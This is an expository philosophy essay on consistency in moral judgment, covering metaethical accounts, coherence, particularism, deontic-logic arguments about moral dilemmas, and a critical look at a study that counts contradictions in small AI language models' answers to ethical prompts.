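# Consistency as a Standard for Moral Judgment under Realism, Constructivism and Expressivism

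## Consistency, coherence and three accounts of moral judgment

Consistency, in ethics, is the absence of conflict within a set of moral judgments. People demand it of parents who punish one child and not the other, of courts and employers, and now of AI models that give moral advice. How much consistency matters depends partly on what a moral judgment is. This is a question in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean, what (if anything) makes them true, and how anyone could know them. Realists, constructivists and expressivists answer it differently. Nearly all of them think someone who judges inconsistently has made a mistake, but they disagree about what the mistake is.

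Dora promised to help a friend move house on Saturday but stayed in bed because she didn't feel like going. Karl made the same promise to another friend and stayed in bed for the same reason. Both friends managed, with some trouble. A judge (any person, body or machine that makes moral judgments) hears the two stories and gives a verdict (a moral judgment about one case) on each. The judge says that it was wrong of Dora to break her promise but not wrong of Karl to break his. When asked what the difference is, the judge can name only irrelevant ones, such as that Dora's friend lived on the third floor and Karl's friend had a cat.

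### Four things called inconsistency

Most people would call this judge inconsistent, yet the two verdicts do not contradict each other. They concern different acts, and as far as logic goes both can be true, just as Dora can be tall and Karl not. A contradiction proper needs a single case: Karl's staying in bed was wrong, and Karl's staying in bed was not wrong. Moral language follows the same basic logic as descriptive language here, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* points out: one action can't be both good and bad at the same time. (It can be good in one respect and bad in another, which is no contradiction.)

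What the judge has done is treat like cases unlike, and it takes two further premises to turn that into a contradiction:

1. Dora's act was wrong.
2. Karl's act was not wrong.
3. If two acts are alike in every respect that matters morally, then either both are wrong or neither is.
4. Dora's act and Karl's act are alike in every respect that matters morally.

It follows from 1, 3 and 4 that Karl's act was wrong, which contradicts 2. Premise 3 is hard to deny. It is closely related to supervenience, the idea that two things can't differ morally without also differing in some non-moral way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* illustrates this with Stan, who lies to his teacher and to his mother. If only one of the lies is wrong, something else about them must differ, perhaps Stan's reasons. But supervenience alone doesn't show that the judge is inconsistent, because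 the two broken promises do differ in non-moral ways, including the third floor and the cat. The argument also needs premise 4, that none of these differences matters, which is itself a moral claim that the judge might dispute.

Now suppose the judge also holds the principle that breaking a promise out of laziness is wrong. The verdict on Karl then conflicts with that principle, whatever the judge says about Dora. The principle, the fact that Karl broke a promise out of laziness, and the verdict that he did nothing wrong cannot all be true. This fault can occur without unequal treatment. A judge who excused both Dora and Karl would treat them alike but contradict the principle twice. The conflict also doesn't show whether the judge should give up the verdict or the principle, since the principle may be too crude.

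People also complain of inconsistency when verdicts change over time. If the judge condemned Karl on Monday and excused him on Friday, the judge may never have held both verdicts at once, so neither day's views need contain any conflict. Often the change is an improvement. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord observes in *Coherentist Epistemology and Moral Theory* (1996) that people before Newton justifiably believed things about the physical world which later evidence and later alternatives made unjustifiable. If the judge learned on Wednesday that Karl had been ill, Friday's verdict is the better one. If the judge learned nothing and considered no new argument, the change is much harder to defend, because it amounts to treating like cases differently, with Karl on Monday and Karl on Friday as the two cases.

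### Coherence

A judge could easily escape all of these charges by excusing everybody, holding no principles and never reconsidering. The resulting judgments would not be admirable, because they would lack coherence, which requires judgments to be consistent, support one another and cover a good range of matters.

Sayre-McCord breaks coherence into three parts. A set of beliefs has *evidential consistency* if the evidence its members provide does not, on balance, count against any of them. This is the minimum, and a set can meet it even if no belief in it supports any other. *Connectedness* is how strongly and extensively the beliefs support one another, and more of it makes the set more coherent. *Comprehensiveness* is how much the set covers. A judge who condemns both Dora and Karl and says nothing more is minimally coherent. One who adds that promises matter because other people make plans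 around them, and that both friends had made such plans, has a more connected view. If that view also covers promises made under threat, or to people who have since died, it is more comprehensive too.

Evidential consistency is stricter than logical consistency in one way, because evidence can count against a belief without contradicting it. Suppose the judge believes that Karl was too ill to get up, but also that on each of the last five such Saturdays he invented an illness and spent the afternoon at the cinema. These beliefs could all be true, but the set is still evidentially inconsistent. Evidential consistency is also looser in another way, since an evidentially consistent set can contain beliefs that cannot all be true, provided the rest of the set supports them equally well.

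The judge of Dora and Karl could be in this position, with equally good grounds for each verdict and for thinking the cases alike. According to Sayre-McCord, someone who notices such a clash has conclusive reason to think that the beliefs are not all true. They may have no reason to drop any particular belief, but they do have a reason to look for grounds to drop one. That seems a fair description of how it feels to be caught in an inconsistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* records the more usual definition of coherence, which requires at least logical consistency. On that definition, the judge is incoherent until they drop one of the beliefs.

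Two features of the definition matter for ranking judges by coherence. First, Sayre-McCord does not suppose that any algorithm fixes how to weigh connectedness against comprehensiveness, so a judge with tightly argued views on a few topics and a judge with looser views on many may have no clear order between them. Second, a belief that conflicts with nothing adds to comprehensiveness even if it is connected to nothing. The judge who assessed Dora and Karl could become slightly more coherent by forming an opinion about zoos, but those verdicts would be no better supported than before. Sayre-McCord also thinks that virtually nobody's beliefs, taken together, are even minimally coherent.

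### What the judge has got wrong

Realists take moral judgments at face value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) gives the example that the claim that Nigel has an obligation to keep his promise purports to report a fact, just as the claim that Nyx is a black cat does, and is true if the facts are as claimed. Realists also hold that some moral claims are true, unlike error theorists, who think that moral claims purport to report facts but are never true. In the stricter sense that contrasts with constructivism, realism adds that moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks of them. David Brink is a representative defender. Brink's *A Coherentist Moral Epistemology*, a chapter of a 1989 book in defence of realism, starts from the existence of moral facts and true moral claims and examines how anyone could come to know them. For a realist, the judge has made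 a mistake about the facts. If the two broken promises really are alike in what matters, then either both were wrong or neither was, so exactly one of the verdicts is false, and the fault lies in that verdict rather than in the inconsistency, which is a sign of it.

Constructivists agree that moral judgments can be correct, but not by matching facts that existed beforehand. A judgment is correct if it follows from a suitable standpoint or a suitable procedure of reasoning. Christine Korsgaard, following Kant, holds that the procedure is to ask whether the principle behind an action could serve as a law for everyone, and that all who reason properly arrive at the same morality (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Constructivism in Metaethics*, 2011). Sharon Street denies that they all arrive at the same morality and ties correctness to what a particular agent already values. Her *What is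 Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010) argues for defining constructivism by a practical standpoint instead of a procedure. Schwartz and Velasco quote her as saying that a normative claim is true if it is "entailed from within the practical point of view", and then ask whether that point of view belongs to the particular agent or to agents in general. Korsgaard could tell the judge that no principle fit for everyone condemns Dora and lets Karl off. Street could say that at least one of the verdicts does not follow from the standpoint that was supposed to support it. Neither would say that the judge had overlooked a fact independent of every standpoint.

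Expressivists deny that moral sentences fundamentally report anything. "Lying is wrong" expresses an attitude to lying, much as booing expresses dislike without stating that one dislikes something. Allan Gibbard has worked the idea out most systematically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*. In a 1990 book, Gibbard took the attitude to be the acceptance of norms, and in a 2003 book, a kind of planning, close to intending. On this account, the judge's fault is to rule out staying in bed in Dora's position but leave it open in Karl's, when the two positions are the same. The judge has not misreported anything. R. M. Hare, an earlier philosopher who treated moral judgments as a kind of universal command, held that calling an act wrong commits one to the same verdict on every relevantly similar act, whoever does it. The judge has gone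 back on that commitment. Philosophers dispute whether attitudes can conflict in the way this requires. The first difficulty is the "negation problem", which is to explain by attitudes alone why "wrong" and "not wrong" are inconsistent.

Realists, constructivists and expressivists differ less in what they would say to the judge than in what they would mean by it. Expressivists, like the others, can say that one of the verdicts is false. Simon Blackburn developed "quasi-realism" to justify talking as if moral judgments were true or false without accepting the realist's commitments, and on a minimal view of truth, calling a claim true is only asserting it again. The three accounts differ more clearly on what it would take for the judge to do better next time.

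### Conflict in the judge and conflict in morality

Moral requirements might also conflict with one another, which is different from a conflict among the judge's own views. Suppose Dora had mistakenly promised the same Saturday to two friends at opposite ends of the country. "Always keep your promises" now requires her to be in two places. Sayre-McCord uses this principle in an earlier paper, *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (1985), to show that even a theory with a single simple rule can generate conflicting directives. If there are moral dilemmas, cases in which a person is required to do each of two things and cannot do both, a judge who says that Dora ought to help the one friend and ought to help the other may be describing her situation accurately. But the judge who condemned Dora and excused Karl is inconsistent whether or not moral requirements conflict.

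Philosophers who build theories from moral convictions disagree about what a clash between convictions shows about morality, and Sayre-McCord distinguishes three approaches. One is to follow the convictions wherever they lead and, if the reasons behind them are inconsistent, to conclude that morality itself is fragmented or inconsistent. Thomas Nagel works in this spirit. Another is to assume that morality is consistent, so that a clash of principles proves that at least one of them needs amending. The most demanding, which Sayre-McCord attributes to John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin, is to require a single connected theory with an answer to every moral question it recognises, and to set aside for the time being any conviction that doesn't fit. The same clash can therefore count as a discovery about morality or as a mistake by the person who feels it, depending on whether one assumes that morality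 is consistent. The clash itself doesn't support that assumption.

People commonly defend consistency on the grounds that it keeps judges honest. If Karl is the judge's nephew, a demand for equal treatment is a good way to reveal it. Sayre-McCord agrees that having to give consistent reasons exposes opinions to scrutiny, although a devious judge can always invent some. On Sayre-McCord's view, it is reasonable to pursue coherence in the hope of finding better theories, but unreasonable to think a theory better because it is coherent. Peter Levine, who prefers to picture a person's moral beliefs as a network, is more sceptical. Levine writes in *a different take on coherence in ethics* that excellent moral thinkers often hold ideas that are in tension, and that removing the inconsistencies can easily make a person's outlook worse.

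In the case of Dora and Karl, suppose that realists are right and that both acted wrongly by breaking their promises. The judge who condemns Dora but excuses Karl has reached one correct verdict out of two. Condemning Karl as well would make both verdicts correct, and excusing Dora as well would make both wrong, yet either change would remove the inconsistency. Constructivists and expressivists would describe the choice differently, because they don't believe in correct answers that are independent of every standpoint and attitude, but they also need some reason to prefer one change to the other. This leaves the question of whether removing an inconsistency makes someone a better judge or only a more consistent one.

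## Telling an inconsistency from a justified difference between cases

Before removing an inconsistency, one has to establish that there is one. The judge who condemned Dora and excused Karl made this easy by citing only the third floor and the cat. Real judges usually have something better to say, and sometimes they are right. A fair test of two suspect verdicts takes four steps:

1. Fix the question. "Was it wrong of Dora to stay in bed?" and "Should Karl's friend forgive him?" are different questions, so a harsh answer to one and a mild answer to the other don't conflict.
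2. Restate both verdicts in the same terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* distinguishes two readings of "breaking a promise is wrong". On the absolute reading, every such act is wrong overall. On the contributory reading, breaking a promise counts against an act, but something else may count for it. A judge who says that the broken promise counts against Dora, and that Karl did nothing wrong overall, has not yet given an overall verdict on Dora.
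3. List the differences between the cases, including differences in what the judge knew.
4. Ask whether the judge would accept any of these differences as relevant elsewhere. If the cat excuses Karl, it should also excuse Dora once her friend gets a cat. A judge who would still condemn her was not relying on the cat.

If the fourth step rules out everything on the list, the verdicts conflict. If something remains, the judge may be consistent but still wrong, like someone who sincerely excuses everybody who lets down a cat owner.

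### Supervenience and universalizability

The test rests on supervenience and universalizability. Supervenience means that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. This requires very little of a judge, because any two real acts differ somehow. Supervenience also doesn't supply usable principles. A complete description of Dora's Saturday, followed by "any act like this is wrong", would be a true generalisation, but it would include every detail, even the third floor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), philosophers on both sides of the debate about moral principles agree that such generalisations are not principles, partly because they explain nothing.

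The strength of the supervenience claim matters when one of the cases is imaginary. Weak supervenience, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* defines it, requires otherwise identical acts to have the same moral status only if they are in the same possible world (a complete way things might have been). It allows that maximising happiness makes acts right in one world and obeying Kant's categorical imperative makes them right in another. A judge could then condemn the real Karl and excuse an imaginary Karl who did the same thing. Strong supervenience rules this out, and many philosophers prefer it because they find it incredible that right and wrong could vary for no reason.

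James Klagge proposed a version about judges instead of acts, in which anyone who treats two cases as morally different while believing them identical in every other respect makes a mistake. The mistake might be a false judgment, an unjustified one, a misuse of moral words or a moral failing. Klagge's version doesn't presuppose moral facts, so expressivists can accept it as easily as realists. R. M. Hare thought the mistake was a misuse of words. If someone insists that one of two exactly similar acts is right and the other wrong, listeners are puzzled at first and then suspect that the speaker is confused. Critics reply that listeners may suspect confusion only because it is the most charitable explanation for why someone would deny something obvious.

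Hare's universalizability, the commitment to judge relevantly similar acts alike whoever does them, is a stronger requirement because it also covers cases that are not identical. If the judge excuses Karl for being the judge's nephew, the judge must also let other judges excuse their nephews, even one who failed to turn up to help this judge move house. Universalizability doesn't require simple rules, though. Hare distinguished universal principles from general ones, and a universal principle can have many exceptions as long as it names nobody. Universalizability also doesn't determine which similarities are relevant, so the test needs its fourth step.

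### Reasoning from like cases

In papers published from 2012 onward, Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe how people compare cases without having a principle to apply, which they call moral consistency reasoning. It starts when someone gives opposite verdicts on two cases that seem alike in morally relevant respects. People strongly dislike being in this position, which pushes them to resolve the conflict. Campbell and Kumar aim to describe both how people resolve such conflicts and how they should.

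In *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, Levine gives the example of someone who admires a man and a woman for their commitment to each other over thirty years of marriage, but disapproves of two men who have lived together for just as long with the same commitment. This person can resolve the apparent inconsistency in three ways. They can stop admiring the married couple, perhaps deciding that staying together is no great achievement. They can come to admire the two men. Or they can find a relevant difference between the couples, and the obvious candidate is that one couple are of opposite sexes. But if they admire loyalty between two male friends as much as loyalty between a man and a woman, they treat that difference as relevant only in the verdict they want to defend. The similarity between the cases doesn't by itself settle which verdict they should give up.

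The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* presents Campbell and Kumar's account as an optimistic response to embarrassing findings that people's verdicts on imaginary cases, even professional philosophers' verdicts, shift with arbitrary things such as the order of presentation. One explanation is that a fast, emotional way of thinking clashes with a slower, more deliberate one. On Campbell and Kumar's view, comparing cases is a good way to cope with this clash. It may not be good enough, because if the impression that two cases are alike also comes from the fast way of thinking, the comparison will inherit its errors.

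### The particularist objection

Jonathan Dancy calls the argument about the two couples a "switching argument", because it takes a feature that counts in favour of something in a familiar case and carries it over to a new one. He objects that the feature may not count the same way in the new case. Dancy is the leading particularist, which means roughly that he denies that morality depends on principles. The main support for his particularism is holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts for an act in one case can count against it in another, or not count at all. For example, the fact that a remark is funny is usually a reason to make it, but it may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive, and it may be a stronger reason than usual if the mood is too sombre.

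On this view, someone who approves of a joke at a party and condemns the same joke at a funeral may be responding to a relevant difference between the two settings. Commitment can also count in favor of a relationship in one case and against it in another. Thirty years of loyalty between two swindlers, for example, is not admirable. The fourth step of the test therefore seems to ask too much, because a difference could matter in one case and in no other.

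This is right about jokes, but it helps an inconsistent judge less than it seems to. Holists generally agree that when a feature changes its force, something in the context explains why, as the presence of mourners does at the funeral. Someone who thinks that commitment counts for less between two men has to name what explains the change, and so does the judge of Dora and Karl. The fourth step should therefore let a judge say that a difference matters in one case but not in another only if the judge can say what else differs between the cases. An ingenious judge can keep finding further differences for some time, but each one adds a claim that others can test on new cases.

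Generalists, who defend moral principles, think that Dancy has not refuted them. Some write the exception into the principle, as in "killing is wrong except in self-defence", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue more broadly that reasons could depend on context, as holism claims, and still be governed by a principle. On their reading of Kant, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the happiness is compatible with the categorical imperative, and otherwise counts for nothing. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that held would be cosmic accidents. Particularists also hold that no finite formula describes how the reasons in a case combine into a verdict. In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) argues that this leaves them without a coherent notion of a reason for action.

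Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss a middle position, weak particularism, on which some features change direction between cases and others never do. Cullity notes that its defenders can't appeal to holism about all reasons, since they think some reasons are exceptions. This is probably the most useful of these views for anyone testing a judge, because it makes a switching argument about cruelty for fun much safer than one about humour.

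### Verdicts that new facts reverse

A judge may also reverse a verdict because of new facts. Moral reasoning is defeasible, meaning that new facts can undermine a conclusion that the known facts support, even if none of the known facts turns out to be false. In deductive logic, by contrast, whatever follows from some premises still follows when one adds others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on particularism and generalism describes several attempts to state moral principles that allow for this. Richard Holton suggests that "lying is wrong" has an unstated clause: if an act is a lie, *and that's it*, it is wrong. "That's it" means that, given the facts, no other principle supersedes this one. Mark Lance and Margaret Little propose that lying is wrong in normal conditions. In a game where deception is part of the fun, conditions aren't normal and the rule has no point.

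Someone who says that lying is wrong and then bluffs at poker with a clear conscience is inconsistent only if they meant the rule to have no exceptions. Anyone who translates their words into logic has to decide whether they meant it that way, and a translator who always assumes so will find contradictions that the speaker never committed.

### Counting contradictions in AI models' answers

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, applied such translations to AI language models and reported contradiction rates of up to 78%. They wrote four scenarios:

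- A mother with late-stage dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child comforts her with a lie.
- A library manager must choose between busy branches and an even spread of funds.
- A hospital director funds palliative care for ten dying children instead of a screening clinic that would save fifty adults a year.
- A manager must decide whether to dismiss a remorseful employee who has repeatedly broken the rules.

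For each scenario they wrote nine prompts, three each in the spirit of deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules), utilitarianism (outcomes) and virtue ethics (character). Each prompt contained the fixed scenario, a sentence of moral commentary and the question "Is this morally correct?" Three small models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, answered all 36 prompts. Google's Gemini models and human annotators then translated the 108 answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory, permissible and forbidden. Nokhiz and colleagues compared each model's three answers for the same scenario and school in pairs. This gave three comparisons per model, so each cell below is out of nine.

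| Prompts | Dementia | Library | Hospital | Employee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 9 of 36 |
| Utilitarianism | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 of 36 |
| Virtue ethics | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 of 36 |

The 78% figure comes from the top left cell, seven pairs out of nine. The rate over the whole study was 19 out of 108, or about 18%.

The seven pairs do badly on the test, first because the question was not fixed. In one deontological prompt on the dementia case, "this" means lying to the mother, and in the other two it means telling her the truth, so answering "yes" could mean approving of opposite acts. The verdicts don't clash either, since GPT-OSS leaned towards lying in all three answers. Its two contradictions concern whether Kantian ethics ever permits lying to a patient who can't understand the truth. That may be a real conflict, but it is about what Kantian ethics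 permits rather than whether to lie to the mother.

The three contradictions the paper reports for Llama come from answers in which the right choice "depends on" things such as motives, consequences and the mother's needs. The translation into formulas turned "depends on" into "if and only if". Even so, the formulas can all be true together, and the paper concludes only that the statements in one pair "do not completely align". One of Mistral's two contradictions is between a claim that respecting the mother's right to the truth is essential and a claim that telling her may be a duty, which are compatible. The other is between a universal duty not to deceive and the view that the matter depends on individual values, but Mistral had put both ideas into a single answer.

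In other cases, the prompts differed in ways that ought to matter. In one utilitarian prompt about the library, funding small rural branches produces a "massive surge" in benefit, while in another, spreading the money evenly overwhelms the busy branches and reduces total use. A utilitarian who gave the same answer to both would need to justify it. Nokhiz and colleagues suggest that the models may have been responding to such differences.

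Differences between the prompts don't justify some of the contradictions. In one utilitarian prompt about the hospital, the researchers suggested that relieving the children's agony might do more good than the clinic, and Llama called it questionable to put the children first. In another, they argued that the clinic would preserve the most years of life, and Llama called choosing the children morally correct. These arguments support the reverse of the verdicts Llama gave. Perhaps four or five of the 16 contradictions under deontological and utilitarian prompts involve opposing verdicts on the same choice, as this one does.

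The method also missed at least one inconsistency. Two of the deontological prompts about the library favoured an even spread of funds. Llama called priority for the busy branches more defensible in response to one, but recommended the even spread in response to the other. The study did not count this as a contradiction, presumably because Llama called the even spread justifiable in its second answer, and a policy can be justifiable but less defensible than another. Each model answered each prompt only once, so some of these reversals may be due to chance rather than the wording.

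## Whether a consistent judge can accept conflicting duties

Two verdicts can also seem to conflict when they concern different acts and treat nobody unequally. For example, Dora could end up with promises to two friends for the same Saturday without having made a mistake. Suppose she promises to help Ana move on Saturday and to help Ben move on the day his lease ends, which is Sunday. Ben's landlord then brings the date forward to Saturday. Ana and Ben live at opposite ends of the country, and neither can find anyone else to help. The judge says that Dora ought to help Ana and that she ought to help Ben.

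If both verdicts are true and neither duty overrides the other, Dora faces a moral dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* illustrates overriding with a case from Plato, in which Socrates says it would be wrong to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind. The duty to prevent harm overrides the duty to return the weapon, so the duties conflict but there is no dilemma. Dora's promises, by contrast, are the same kind of duty as each other, and it matters equally to Ana and Ben that she keeps them.

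The two verdicts don't contradict each other. "Dora ought to help Ana" contradicts "it is not the case that Dora ought to help Ana", which the judge hasn't said. Adding that she can't help both produces a contradiction only with further principles about "ought", and philosophers have used two sets of them.

### Two derivations

In the symbols of deontic logic, the logic of obligation, OA means that the agent ought to do A, and ◇A that the agent can do A. Let A be helping Ana and B helping Ben. The *agglomeration argument* runs:

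1. Dora ought to help Ana. (OA)
2. Dora ought to help Ben. (OB)
3. Dora cannot help both. (¬◇(A & B))
4. Agglomeration: if she ought to do A and ought to do B, she ought to do both. ((OA & OB) → O(A & B))
5. "Ought implies can": if she ought to do both, she can do both. (O(A & B) → ◇(A & B))
6. From 1, 2 and 4, Dora ought to help both. (O(A & B))
7. From 5 and 6, Dora can help both. (◇(A & B))

Line 7 contradicts line 3. The *exclusion argument* starts from the same three lines but uses neither agglomeration nor "ought implies can":

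1. Dora ought to help Ana. (OA)
2. Dora ought to help Ben. (OB)
3. Dora cannot help both. (¬◇(A & B))
4. From 3, if she helps Ben, she necessarily doesn't help Ana. (□(B → ¬A))
5. The exclusion rule: one ought to avoid whatever excludes what one ought to do. (If □(B → ¬A), then OB → O¬A)
6. From 2, 4 and 5, Dora ought to refrain from helping Ana. (O¬A)
7. Nothing is both required and forbidden. (OA → ¬O¬A)
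8. From 1 and 7, it is not the case that Dora ought to refrain from helping Ana. (¬O¬A)

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. The available exits differ in which argument they stop:

| Claim to give up | Agglomeration argument | Exclusion argument |
|---|---|---|
| Both duties bind | Fails | Fails |
| Agglomeration | Fails | Stands |
| "Ought implies can" | Fails | Stands |
| The exclusion rule | Stands | Fails |
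| Nothing is both required and forbidden | Stands | Fails |

Someone who denies that there are dilemmas therefore avoids both arguments, while someone who accepts them has to give up two principles. Most of the debate has been about the agglomeration argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as odd, because the principles in the exclusion argument are more plausibly true by virtue of what "ought" means.

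### Denying that both duties bind

W. D. Ross held that in such a conflict Dora has two *prima facie* duties, each of which would be her actual duty if nothing opposed it, but at most one actual duty. This works well if Ben needs a lift to hospital and Ana only wants company, but less well if the promises are equal, because the rule about keeping promises can't override itself. Opponents of dilemmas usually say that Dora's actual duty is then disjunctive: she ought to help Ana or help Ben. Most people already think this way about someone who can save only one of two drowning swimmers. The disjunctive answer is harder to accept when every option is terrible. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will die, and will have both killed if she refuses. It may be true that she ought to save one or the other, but this seems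 to leave something out.

McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, gives a positive reason for denying that there are genuine dilemmas. People facing apparent dilemmas ask for advice beforehand and wonder afterwards whether they did the right thing, and both seem sensible. If Dora's dilemma were genuine, an adviser could tell her only that she ought to help each friend, which she already knew. One reply is that Dora has reason to ask because she can't be sure her dilemma is genuine. McConnell answers that anyone who says this must treat every case as if it had a solution, and can no longer point to any case as a known dilemma.

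That does not seem to follow. A doctor can have good reason to think that some patients with a certain symptom have nothing treatable, and still test them all. The argument also fits equal promises badly. Dora will probably ask how to choose and what to say to the friend she lets down, not which promise is stronger.

### Giving up a principle about "ought"

Bernard Williams prefers to give up agglomeration. In "Ethical Consistency", a 1965 essay in *Problems of the Self*, he points out that someone in Dora's position thinks she ought to do *each* of two things, not that she ought to do *both*. Other evaluative words don't agglomerate. For example, it can be prudent to do one thing and prudent to do another, but not prudent to do both. Similarly, Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both. Williams claims only that agglomeration isn't self-evident for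 "ought" and that moral thought looks more realistic without it, not that these points refute it.

Williams rejects the argument that "ought implies can" cancels one of Dora's duties. According to that argument, if Dora helps Ben, she won't be able to help Ana, so it isn't the case that she ought to. Helping either friend would therefore release her from her duty to the other. Williams objects that the same reasoning would excuse someone who broke a promise merely because they felt like doing something else. It follows only that once Dora is at Ben's flat, it is no longer true that she ought *then* to help Ana. It may still be true that she ought to have helped Ana.

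Dropping agglomeration altogether blocks some conclusions that an agent should draw, as Beirlaen (2011) shows in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* with an example from John Horty. The law says that Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service. Smith is a pacifist and ought not to fight. He should conclude that he ought to perform alternative service, but in standard deontic logic he can derive this only by first combining his two duties. Beirlaen therefore restricts agglomeration to acts that the agent can do together. This allows Smith's duties to be combined, since he can satisfy both, but not Dora's.

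Restrictions like this can still lead to absurd duties. Suppose Dora ought to help Ana and also ought not to help Ana. By the usual rules, the first duty implies that she ought to help Ana or rob a bank. She can rob a bank without helping Ana, so the restricted principle combines this duty with her duty not to help Ana, and it follows that she ought to rob a bank. Beirlaen instead describes conflicts as two duties that the facts prevent anyone from fulfilling together, and thinks this may avoid the problems that Lou Goble found in earlier restrictions. It does block the argument here, because Dora's duties are then to help Ana and to help Ben, and logic alone doesn't rule out doing both. But if the judge also accepts the exclusion rule, the duty to help Ben implies a duty not to help Ana, and it follows again that Dora ought to rob a bank.

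So Beirlaen's solution works only for someone who also gives up the exclusion rule. Williams distrusted that rule, partly because it hides the real source of the conflict. The general principle behind it, that whatever an obligatory act necessarily involves is also obligatory, faces a separate objection. You ought to help the man whom robbers have beaten, and you can't do that unless robbers have beaten him, so the principle seems to imply that robbers ought to have beaten him. Yet people rely on the exclusion rule all the time. If Dora ought to be at Ana's by nine, and staying out until dawn would prevent it, she ought not to stay out until dawn. A judge could make an exception for cases where the excluded act is itself a duty, but would need some reason for it besides wanting to keep dilemmas possible.

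Others give up "ought implies can". Walter Sinnott-Armstrong describes Adams, who ought to meet Brown in a bar at five but deliberately stays at work until he can't get there in time. If "ought" implies "can", Adams seems to have escaped his duty by making himself unable to fulfil it. Beirlaen replies that Adams isn't behaving as rationally as morality presupposes, but this doesn't help much, because moral judgments have to cover people who behave badly. Williams's point about tenses is a better reply. At five, Adams no longer ought to set off, but he ought to have left earlier. Giving up "ought implies can" while keeping agglomeration also has the unattractive result that Dora ought to be at both ends of the country.

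The least popular way for a consistent judge to accept conflicting duties is to say that the same act can be both required and forbidden. E. J. Lemmon believed in moral dilemmas, but he thought that a deontic logic without the principle that no act is both required and forbidden would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

### Marcus on consistent rules

Ruth Barcan Marcus asked whether a moral code that produces dilemmas must be inconsistent. In "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980), she proposed that a set of rules is consistent if there is a possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. McConnell observes in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* (1988) that this mirrors the usual definition for sentences, which are consistent if they can all be true together. "Always keep your promises" passes, since there is a possible world in which landlords never change dates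 and so promises never conflict. Williams mentions a pair of rules that would fail: never take part in any blood sport, and go foxhunting.

The judge's rules are consistent by Marcus's definition, but this doesn't make the judge's verdicts consistent. Someone who accepts both verdicts on Dora, along with agglomeration and "ought implies can", is still committed to a contradiction about this Saturday, even if no conflict arises in other possible worlds. The test is also very lenient. A rule that everyone must spend the whole of Saturday with each of their friends would pass, because there is a possible world in which nobody has more than one friend. McConnell adds that the definition doesn't help a defence lawyer who must both keep a client's confidence and be candid with the court when the client lies under oath. Rules that generate such conflicts may be consistent, but they are not "uniquely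 action-guiding", because they recommend incompatible acts.

Marcus also argued that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts seldom arise. Dora, for example, could stop promising help on days that other people can change. Williams agrees that people should sometimes draw this lesson from a conflict, and says the reason to avoid such situations is that both duties apply in them. But someone who thinks Dora had only a disjunctive duty can give her the same advice, because she still had to let a friend down. The advice therefore isn't evidence that dilemmas exist.

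### Guilt that remains

Suppose Dora decides, after careful thought, that helping Ana is the better choice. She helps Ana and still feels guilty about Ben. Defenders of dilemmas call this remaining guilt "moral residue". Some argue that Dora's guilt is appropriate, and that it would have been equally appropriate if she had helped Ben instead. They add that guilt is appropriate only if one has done something wrong, and conclude that Dora was going to do something wrong whatever she did.

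Williams's example is Agamemnon, who kills his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail. Williams says that Agamemnon lies awake at night "not because of a doubt, but because of a certainty", and that only a glib moralist would call him irrational for it, even if he is convinced that he did the better thing.

McConnell (1978) objects that the appropriate feeling may be regret, which doesn't involve thinking that one has done wrong. An army medic who saves a soldier's life by amputating a leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain but need not feel guilty about the operation. To insist that Dora should feel guilt and not just regret assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. Williams had partly answered this by arguing that distress at causing pain might be a natural reaction, but regret at breaking a promise must come from a moral thought. That is true, but the thought might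 be "I let Ben down" rather than "I acted wrongly". Fives (2024) likewise argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should feel regret for not acting on a defeated reason.

Guilt isn't a reliable sign of wrongdoing either. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a careful driver who kills a boy whose sled slides under his car. The driver did nothing wrong, yet it would be strange if he felt no guilt. Owing someone an apology also doesn't show that one acted wrongly. Ross thought that a person who breaks a minor promise to help someone in need should still make it up to the person they promised. Moral residue is therefore weak evidence for dilemmas, though it counts against any view on which Dora may forget about Ben.

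### A moral objection to dilemmas

Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, finds the principles in the two derivations attractive but doesn't think they settle the matter, because defenders of dilemmas can reasonably reject some of them. His own argument is moral. He uses "genuine moral dilemma" only for a situation in which whatever one does is wrong and makes blame or guilt appropriate. Saying that Sophie faces such a dilemma treats a victim as a wrongdoer, by holding her to demands that nobody could meet.

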